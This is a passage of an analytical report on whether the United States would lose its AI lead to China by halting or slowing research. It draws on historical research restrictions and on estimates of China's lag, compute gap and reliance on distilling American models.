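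*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting how many later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important early stem cell papers each year until 2007. For comparison, it did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American researchers had pioneered both fields in 1998, laboratories did not usually work on both, and no government had restricted RNA interference.

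This comparison controls for changes that affected American biology in general. Suppose that Americans and foreigners at first cite both sets of papers equally often. A few years later, for every 100 foreign papers citing each set, there are 80 American papers citing the RNA interference set but only 33 citing the stem cell set. The United States has lost ground in both fields, and the loss specific to stem cells is 1 − 33/80, or 59%.

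Furman and colleagues estimate a fall of that size for 2002–03, after a 51% fall in 2001. American output was only 29% below the expected level over 2004–07, and by 2007 they could no longer detect a shortfall. By this measure, American research recovered in about six years, while the limits were still in force.

The early fall may be partly an artefact. Bush announced his policy in August 2001, and Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. They attribute the 2001 fall to uncertainty after the election of late 2000, but many of that year's papers must have come from work begun before it. When they used other stem cell research as the comparison, the only significant American fall was in 2002–03. If Americans had simply switched from embryonic cells to other stem cells, this comparison should have shown a bigger fall than the first one. Either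 the policy hurt American stem cell research as a whole, or the United States was losing ground in it for other reasons.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted papers on the cells directly and found no significant effect on the American total. From 1999 to 2010 the United States produced 34% of these papers, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference and more than its 29% share of other stem cell papers. The two studies partly agree, because both found an early American lag. The lag barely affects the 2015 paper's average for the whole period because it counted only 42 papers worldwide in the first five years. The 16 papers in the citation study drew about 500 citations a year on average, so many of the early citations probably came from papers that mentioned the cells without studying them.

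Private money and foreign partners helped American research recover. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities had almost fully recovered after 2003, while those elsewhere still lagged somewhat in 2007. Leading universities found it easier to attract donors. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million for it by 2006. American papers with foreign co-authors fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State governments funded research too late to start the recovery, but they were providing $250 million by 2007. Vakili and colleagues found that output then rose sharply in the states that had provided funding early and fell in those that never did.

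Few restrictions would be easier to recover from. The federal government refused to pay for some of the work but forbade none of it. The scientists stayed, and other stem cell research kept them able to understand and use new findings. Foreign laboratories published their results and accepted American partners, and the field was small enough for donors to support. Countries with tighter rules did much worse. The ten that Vakili and colleagues list, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, together produced 28% of the world's papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells.

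The American limits also encouraged competitors. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working on regenerative medicine called it a strategic field to enter because countries such as the United States were reluctant to pursue it. This is some evidence that foreign states increase their research when a leader holds back, although the interviews don't show by how much.

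A country that restricts research can also develop an alternative to the restricted technology. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 his group and Thomson's both did the same with human cells. Japan was among the ten countries with tight rules and had a weak record in embryonic research, but it still led in the alternative. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't capture such new approaches.

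### Europe's moratorium on modified crops

The European Union restricted the sale of genetically modified crops but not research on them. It stopped approving new ones in 1998, and the next year several governments said they would block approvals until the rules on safety and labelling were stricter. No law imposed this moratorium. According to Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends*, it ended on 19 May 2004, when the European Commission approved a pest-resistant sweetcorn as food.

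Requests to start European field trials of genetically modified crops fell sharply, even though the trials were still legal. There were 254 requests in 1998, 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002, according to Nature Biotechnology's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, while the United States had 900 to 1,100 a year. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) attributes the fall mainly to the moratorium.

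This suggests that a ban on use threatens research more than it did in the microbe example, where Northland could forbid the microbe's use and keep its laboratories working. A government can do that if it pays for the laboratories, but a company that can't sell a modified crop has little reason to test one. The NZ Herald reported that in a survey for the Commission, 61% of private companies said they had cancelled projects on modified organisms in the previous four years.

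But the companies also had few willing customers. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* reports a 2002 poll in which 44% of Europeans expected biotechnology to improve their lives. Support was strong for medical uses but weak for use in food. Some supermarkets had already removed modified ingredients from their own products. Environment Daily's *New EU rules fail to halt fall in GM research* (2004) reports that fear that people would destroy the plants discouraged trials, and that trials kept falling steeply in most member countries after new rules came into force in 2001. *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, a report by the Commission's research news service, CORDIS, says that only about 22% of respondents to the Commission's survey gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling projects, although the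 survey team considered it the main cause of the decline.

The moratorium was partly a response to public hostility, so comparing trials before and after 1998 can't separate the effects of the two. A comparison with the United States has the same problem, because the approval system there was working and shoppers were less worried.

The years after 2004 are more informative, because research should have returned once the moratorium ended if the moratorium had been the main obstacle. CORDIS's *Strong decrease in field trials with genetically modified plants in the EU* reported that the survey team had expected trials to increase because companies had many modified plants in development. Klaus Menrad, who wrote the survey report, had warned that the longer the moratorium lasted, the more likely companies would be to move their research abroad. But the German company BASF announced in 2012,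 almost eight years after the moratorium ended, that it was moving the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. It said it was moving because many European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology. This suggests that demand mattered at least as much as the moratorium, although European approvals had remained slow and unpredictable.

Patent counts don't reliably show how much research left Europe. If patents are counted by owner, BASF's inventions would be credited to Germany even if its scientists made them in North Carolina. A count of patents granted in Europe may include inventions made anywhere.

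Europe kept access to much of the technology. It had approved modified soya before the moratorium and went on importing it for animal feed, so its livestock farmers could benefit from a crop that European farmers did not grow. In 2018 Bayer, another German firm, bought Monsanto, the American company that had led the field. A rich state can thus buy its way back into a technology if the leading firm is for sale and based in a friendly country.

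### Soviet genetics after 1948

In the 1920s Soviet genetics was admired abroad. The plant breeder Nikolai Vavilov collected seeds in about 50 countries, and American geneticists came to work in Soviet laboratories. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the agronomist Trofim Lysenko destroyed the field. Lysenko rejected genes, believed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings, and promised Stalin quick increases in crop yields. In August 1948 he told a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that the Communist Party had approved his doctrine. Only eight of the 56 other speakers had defended genetics.

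That autumn the authorities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. Several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted. The authorities also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in experiments. The police had already shot or imprisoned many of the best people before the ban. Vavilov died of starvation in prison in 1943. Soyfer (2001) lists soil science, statistics and cybernetics among the other fields that collapsed.

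Some Soviet scientists could still learn what foreigners had discovered. Aleksandr Imshenetskii became director of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microbiology in 1949 and later visited Japan, Britain, Sweden, the United States and Canada. *Emergence of Molecular Biology*, a chapter on Soviet biology, uses his articles to show how little he learned from what he saw. After a genetics symposium in Japan in 1956, three years after the discovery of DNA's double helix, he called descriptions of bacteria in terms of genes and DNA highly speculative. His colleague V. L. Ryzhkov had already objected in print that many laboratories had verified the foreign results. Such research reached a proper scale only after 1966, when a different microbiologist began to lead a new institute.

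This is close to what Cohen and Levinthal mean by lockout, because the institute had access to the discoveries but its director did not recognise their value. The ban was not the only cause. The chapter attributes part of the Soviet resistance to older traditions in microbiology, and some Western microbiologists had similar doubts in the 1950s. However, the Western doubters were a small minority, and no state doctrine supported them.

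Soviet genetics recovered first where powerful scientists could protect it. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against Lysenko's dominance. In 1956–57 several physics institutes opened genetics laboratories, and the Academy founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk. A Leningrad geneticist published the first new genetics textbook in 1963. Genetics returned fully to teaching and research after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also supported Lysenko, fell from power in October 1964.

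Even then, Lysenko's followers kept many of their posts and went on training students. The man who had chaired the 1948 meeting was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. Saito and Semenov report in *How was biology education reformed in Russia after the Lysenko period?* that the subject was almost unknown in provincial universities, and that its recovery depended on training teachers. When Lysenko died in 1976, *Time* judged that Soviet biology was only then recovering. If that journalist's estimate is right, recovery took at least 12 years after a 16-year ban.

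The ban may have weakened the Soviet Union as well as its genetics research. From 1963 the country bought large amounts of foreign grain, and in 1980 the United States exploited this dependence by restricting grain sales after the invasion of Afghanistan. But collective farming and bad weather probably contributed more to the shortages than the lack of geneticists did. The Soviet Union could also buy some of the results of genetics without accepting the theory. In 1955 it bought hybrid maize seed from Roswell Garst, an Iowa farmer, although Lysenko rejected the inbreeding used to produce it. Planting the seed required far less expertise than developing the next variety.

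A government that halted research out of fear of a technology would have no reason to burn textbooks or promote people who denied the underlying science. The Soviet case is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effects of an ordinary moratorium. It does show how long recovery can take once a state has lost its teachers as well as its researchers.

### American nuclear fuel reprocessing

Reprocessing recovers uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both can go into new fuel, but the plutonium can also go into bombs. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, partly in the hope that other countries would also hold back. A nearly finished private plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, never opened.

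The American example did not persuade France, Britain, Japan or the Soviet Union to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel. France expanded its plant at La Hague and reprocessed fuel for foreign customers. But American diplomatic pressure helped persuade France to drop the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in 1978, and that pressure was more credible because the United States had given up its own plant.

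President Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no company restarted commercial reprocessing. Uranium was cheap and utilities were cancelling reactors, so companies had little reason to recycle fuel. A company that had watched Barnwell fail might also have feared that the next president would change the policy again, so the lack of investment doesn't prove the ban was harmless.

The United States later wanted a related technology, the manufacture of mixed-oxide fuel, which blends plutonium and uranium for ordinary reactors. In 2000 it agreed with Russia that each would dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programme. The United States decided to turn most of its share into this fuel and bought the plant design from the French company that ran La Hague. Construction began in South Carolina in 2007. The estimated cost rose from about $5 billion to about $17 billion, and the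 government cancelled the plant in 2018 after spending roughly $5 billion on it.

France already had a working plant of this kind and was willing to sell, so adopting the design should have been easy. But the builders had to adapt it to American regulations and to weapons plutonium, in a country where few suppliers or workers had recent experience of nuclear construction. This fits the argument that drawings don't include the know-how to use them. The 1977 decision can explain only part of the trouble, though, because two ordinary reactors under construction in Georgia in the same years also ran far over budget, and the United States had never banned reactors. The plant would also have used plutonium that was already separated, so its failure is weak evidence of how hard it would have been to resume reprocessing itself.

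The United States probably lost little of value by giving up commercial reprocessing. Recycled plutonium supplies only about a tenth of France's nuclear electricity, generally at a higher cost than fresh uranium. Britain has closed its reprocessing plants and has found no use for its roughly 140 tonnes of civil plutonium. Japan planned to finish a large plant at Rokkasho in 1997 but had postponed its completion 27 times by 2024. The United States did give up experience that would be valuable if uranium became scarce. Its military position didn't suffer, because the government kept separating plutonium for weapons in its own plants until the late 1980s.

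### Why some fields recovered faster

| Case | What remained legal | Trained people | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| American stem cells, 2001–09 | All research, with private or state money | Mostly stayed | About six years, before the limits ended |
| European crops, 1998–2004 | All research, but no approval of new crops | Some company research moved abroad | Incomplete; demand stayed weak |
| Soviet genetics, 1948–64 | Very little genetics | Dismissed or silenced; many killed earlier | At least 12 years after the ban |
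| American reprocessing, 1977–81 | Military reprocessing and some research | Commercial industry dispersed | Commercial plants never restarted |

The table can't show which differences mattered most, because the longest ban was also the most complete and by far the most brutal. Comparisons within a single case are better evidence. Leading and weaker American universities faced the same federal limits for the same number of years, and those with access to other funding recovered sooner. Researchers in the ten countries with tight stem cell rules could read the same journals as American researchers over the same period, but those countries fell much further behind. These comparisons suggest that how complete a restriction is matters a great deal, although countries with tight rules may also have had less interest in the research.

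The Soviet case gives some evidence that having someone who understood the field mattered more than having access to foreign laboratories. Geneticists in the physics institutes restarted their work years before the ban ended, while the Institute of Microbiology lagged even though its director travelled abroad.

Foreign scientists published freely on stem cells, modified crops and genetics, so open publication can't explain the differences. It did make all three fields easier to re-enter than a field where a rival keeps its results secret.

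The effect of a restriction's length is harder to isolate. The harm to American stem cell research shrank while the limits were still in force, because scientists found other money and partners. The Soviet restriction on genetics lasted 16 years, long enough for universities to train a generation of teachers who didn't know the subject. A long restriction seems to do the most damage when it stops the training of new scientists, which the American limits never did.

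A government can lift a ban without bringing the research back. American firms did not resume reprocessing in 1981, and European crop research did not fully return after 2004, because companies saw too little profit in either. A state that plans to halt commercial research and restart it later may therefore have to pay for the restart itself.

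## How much does Chinese AI progress depend on American progress?

China is the only country close enough to the United States in AI to overtake it during an American halt. How soon it could do so depends on how far behind it is and how much its pace relies on American laboratories. Analysts regularly measure the lag and broadly agree on its size, but nobody has measured that reliance, and the best estimates rest on several uncertain assumptions.

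### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index accounts for the difficulty of each test, so it can compare models that were tested differently. Since 2023, every top-scoring model has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

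These lags measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now, which is different from how long China will take to match the newest American model. A blog post by scaling01 (2026), *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimates both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot announced in July 2026. K3 scored about 155.5 on Epoch's index, by a preliminary calculation, and American models had reached that level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The strongest American model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored about 161. If Chinese scores continued on their trend, they would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview.

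Three of the 11 months had already passed when K3 appeared, so the remaining catch-up time was a little under eight months, or about five if Moonshot kept to its own trend. The projection extends a trend from years when American laboratories kept releasing better models for Chinese firms to learn from. If China needed those releases, an American halt that July would have lengthened the wait, as in Gan's model.

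### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put K3 only about a month and a half behind. That index gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and to agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job by itself, and K3 is good at both. In advanced mathematics, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model.

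Chinese models also do better on tests whose questions are public. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese laboratories may be unintentionally training for the tests.

Government estimates fall in the same range. NDTV's *Chinese AI Innovations Like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found China's leading open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) to be four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites a British government figure of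 about eight months.

The gap sounds smallest in the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023, according to War on the Rocks. Arena ranks models by which of two answers its users prefer. That percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising, and it could understate the gap if users often ask questions that both models answer well.

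Most of these comparisons date models by their release, so they understate the American lead if American firms hold finished models back for longer than Chinese firms do. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, or a version of it, six weeks before its launch. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds two months to the American lead for this reason, which would bring it to about nine months.

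The lag may also have grown late in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47, although Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese firm Zhipu, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

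### The lag without American models to learn from

The best-known estimate of China's dependence comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. As ChinaTalk presented it in December 2026, the estimate starts from the gap in compute. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, this gap alone should put China about 13 months behind. IFP estimates that distillation, the training of one model on the output of another, recovers about 6.5 of those months. That leaves China about 6.5 months behind, close to what Epoch measures.

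The numbers fit a rule in which each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. A sixteenfold increase is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips, which is two doublings and does come to 6.5 months under this rule.

The result is sensitive to the compute ratio, and other analysts use lower ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese firms as facing competitors with ten times their compute. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a ratio of five. Applying the same rule to each ratio gives:

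| American compute, relative to Chinese | Lag from compute alone | Months recovered, if the true lag is 7 months | Months recovered, if the true lag is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 0.5 | None |

If the ratio is five, China's shortage of compute explains its whole lag, and it need not have gained anything from American models. That ratio seems to compare whole countries, including chips used for other work, so IFP's comparison of leading laboratories is probably better. But the method can put China's gain at six months or at nothing, depending on the ratio, so it isn't precise enough to settle the dispute.

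The cause of the shorter lag may not be distillation either, since efficient engineering or good data would have the same effect on the table. IFP has some separate evidence, because it calibrated its figure on distillation experiments by the Chinese firm DeepSeek. In one, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that a weak model can learn a great deal from a much stronger one. A very large model like K3, a few months from the frontier, may have less to gain, so these experiments are weak evidence for the figure of 6.5 months.

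Other estimates are similar. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk suspects that China's total gain is a bit more than 6.5 months, because it also learns from American laboratories in ways other than distillation.

On IFP's figures, access to American models halves China's lag, from 13 months to 6.5, but that doesn't mean it supplies half of China's progress. If China lost that access, it would fall 13 months behind and then advance at its old pace, provided its compute kept growing as fast as America's. Gan's diffusion share of 81% refers to speed rather than lag, so neither figure can be used to check the other. Both imply, however, that catching up with an America that had stopped would take China longer than the lag. On IFP's figures, China's own compute would bring it to today's American level in about 13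 months, and learning from existing American models could shorten that time.

### How American progress reaches China

Much of what China learns from American AI development is free. Chinese researchers read American papers and blog posts, and they can see from successful American products which lines of research are worth funding. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek was looking for an ambitious project at the time and had considered nuclear fusion and air taxis.

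Chinese firms also buy training material that American laboratories have already paid to develop. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and training environments, which are simulated tasks used to train a model. According to ChinaTalk, the suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later for much less. A halt would probably reduce this supply, since suppliers would lose the customers who pay most for new material.

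Chinese firms may also learn by hiring experienced staff, or from spies who steal research secrets or trained models. Nobody outside the firms and intelligence agencies knows how much either adds. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay there to work. An American halt might lead some of those who left to return.

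China also depends on American chips, which should supply about two thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese firms buy some legally, smuggle others and rent most of the rest in foreign data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers. The White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

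American firms could still make chips if American research halted, and the supply to China could increase. American customers now buy nearly every advanced chip they can get. If they needed fewer, manufacturers would look for other buyers, and only export controls would keep the chips from going to China.

### How much Chinese firms distil

Many firms use distillation, a standard technique, to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when Chinese firms use it on American models without permission. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have defended it as normal practice, but told American officials they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

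The main evidence of the scale of this distillation comes from the companies' disclosures. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. By comparison, Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train R1, the model that made it famous. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected a further 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million collected by Alibaba.

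Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and some of them deny that distillation explains their progress. Even if the counts are right, they measure how much text the firms collected, not how much it improved their models. CNAS argues that such successful firms would be unlikely to make this effort if it didn't help them. MiniMax's quick reaction during its campaign supports this argument, as it moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the release.

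American firms say they have since blocked most of this distillation. Anthropic says it has early evidence that its defences cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Outsiders haven't verified either figure, and Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round its defences. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its programming skills less well than its mathematical skills, because customers have to see the code.

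To measure how much distillation contributes, somebody would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without data from American models. CNAS points out that the data are secret and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science. These may be the easiest skills to distil, but a firm short of money would also develop them first.

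The crackdown might provide the missing test, because IFP's estimate implies that the lag of Chinese models should now grow towards 13 months. This may be happening, as Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap could widen to nine months. But the United States tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time, and Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had too few chips. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

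In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil other firms' models. He acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind, but he thought that distillation could bring a firm ever closer to the frontier and would hardly ever let it get ahead. If he is right, and the United States stopped AI research, China would be a greater danger to it if Chinese firms had learned to work without American models than if they still copied them.

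### Doubts about distillation, and what China invented

Some people who work on these models think the argument is exaggerated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that training on a frontier model's output is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven. They can be large when a laboratory has no system of its own for teaching a skill, but most of the other benefits come from routine work such as cleaning up data.

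Large firms may also need distillation less than start-ups do. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, whereas a company like Alibaba has plenty from its other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not publicly accused any big technology company of distillation. Anthropic's September report weakens that argument, since by far the largest campaign in it was Alibaba's.

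Chinese laboratories have made inventions of their own, most of them ways to get more from scarce chips. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts. DeepSeek also published GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, that needs less computing power. GRPO scores each attempt at a problem against the model's other attempts, so it does not need a second model to judge them. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, used GRPO to train some of its open models. The leading American companies keep their methods secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese ideas they use.

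According to ChinaTalk, American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones. It cites the Epoch researcher Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find improvements faster, since they can run fewer experiments. This suggests that China would invent more slowly than America did if it had to lead, but not that it would stop inventing. A 2026 War on the Rocks article notes that Moonshot developed its method for running swarms of AI agents in China, and concludes that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress without stopping it.

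### What the United States could adopt from China

If the United States halted research and China overtook it, American firms could learn from Chinese work more easily than Chinese firms learn from American work today. With some exceptions, Chinese laboratories have published details of their models, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress. Many also release the models, which an American company could have running within days.

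Americans already use Chinese models in large numbers. Seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to a Mozilla study cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The biggest models need a lot of hardware. K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for running it. Getting that hardware would be a much smaller obstacle for the United States, which has most of the chips, than for anyone else.

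American laboratories can also build on these models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American firm that learned from Moonshot's Kimi when developing Inkling. This was legal because Moonshot permits it, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the equivalent use of their models' output. Sequoia invests in AI companies and has an interest in looser rules, but its example shows that this can be done.

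A downloaded model doesn't come with everything needed to build the next one. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla counted came with a full account of its training data. American engineers could run a Chinese model, and retrain it if the halt allowed, but they would have to rediscover part of the method before they could build a better one.

The larger uncertainty is whether China would keep publishing its models once it led. Free models make sense for a firm that is behind, because they attract users who would otherwise choose the better American product, but they bring in little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. A Chinese firm with the best model could charge for it, and Beijing might not want to give a rival a model with dangerous cyber capabilities.

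There are already signs of this. Epoch's data list Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's own service, although the firm had published the weights of smaller Qwen models. OpenAI also shared less about its models when it was ahead. It published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but would not disclose even the size of GPT-4 in 2023.

If Chinese firms did the same, American users could still pay for access, and American laboratories might distil Chinese models as Chinese laboratories distil American ones today. China could then restrict that access. The United States could keep every model that Chinese firms had already published, but those models would become outdated as newer ones were developed.

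## Would the United States lose its AI lead by slowing or stopping alone?

Almost nobody in the American dispute wants the United States to stop AI research alone and permanently. Some of the proposals made in late 2026 would halt research temporarily. Others would limit the compute or AI assistance that companies may use in research, or make companies wait longer before releasing a finished model. Opponents tend to answer all of these with the same warning about China, even though a release delay, unlike a halt, wouldn't slow American research at all.

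### Who holds which view

President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown. He said the main thing for the United States was to keep its lead over China, according to Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian news report. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also opposed a slowdown in September 2026.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, had made the argument a year earlier in response to the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes AEI as saying that acting alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". AEI pointed out that, shortly after the statement, Alibaba's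 chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

Wu's announcement is evidence that a Chinese company would carry on, but it doesn't show how fast Chinese companies would move once American ones had stopped, or how much power the United States would lose. The sum is also modest by American standards. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) that companies such as Google and Microsoft were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and that China had nothing equivalent.

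Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly, but warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. He feared that a Chinese lead could "pose grave danger" to the world, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei therefore also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of foreign data centres.

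In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. These questions are fair, since Amodei infers power from technical rank much as Schumer did, but they don't show that the danger is small.

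Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own by postponing the start of pretraining, the first big stage of training, for its next model until at least January 2027, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length matters less in competition with China. If every American laboratory lost six weeks and Chinese firms lost no time, a seven-month lead would shrink to about five and a half months.

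Outsiders can't check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it kept releasing products in September and November. The critic still believes something was delayed, because Anthropic's share prospectus had also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

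### Would China slow down too?

Jeffrey Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that Chinese developers mostly followed American breakthroughs, so regulating American AI would not hand China the lead. Chinese models have since come much closer to the frontier, so the article's account of Chinese weakness is out of date. Its claim that Chinese developers mostly follow American breakthroughs has held up better, because some leading Chinese engineers say the same.

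ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a discussion in Beijing in which Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, said that many people in China will take up an idea once somebody has proved that it works. He said they could be confident of working out the details of pretraining within months. He thought China had too few people willing to risk working on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists.

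At the same event, Justin Lin of Alibaba gave a Chinese company a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao was more optimistic and thought China could realistically catch up in that time. Both were talking about a race in which the American companies keep going, and overtaking them would be much easier if they stopped.

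MTS Live's *America First* notes a tension between the common American claims that Chinese progress comes from copying American models and that China would take over if America slowed. If the first claim is right, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty. The article calls this speculation. The two claims can both be true, because a follower that mostly copies still does some research of its own.

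ChinaTalk made a fuller version of the argument in December 2026. It compares Chinese firms to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another, and concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead. The comparison works well for slowing down but not for stopping, because the cyclist behind can pass a leader who has stopped.

### A full halt

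AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats a temporary halt as the simplest option and a stopgap until better rules are ready. One way to enforce it is to make companies use all their compute to serve existing models to customers, which leaves none for training. Even then, their engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run the models, and a company that expected the halt could generate training data in advance.

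During the halt, Chinese firms would have no new American models to learn from, but they could keep learning from the old ones. AI Futures Project estimates that they would catch up in about a year, the figure used in Gan's model. In that model, more than two thirds of the gap closes in the first six months, so a government that wanted to restart with a useful lead would have to do so well before the year ended.

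Such a halt might even make the old models easier to copy, since companies would have more compute to serve them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Anthropic's Claude in China through foreign proxies, and some also sell their users' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning only partly prevents copying. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. Programming skill is especially hard to protect, and AI research is mostly programming, so the skill Chinese firms could copy best during a halt would also help them most afterwards.

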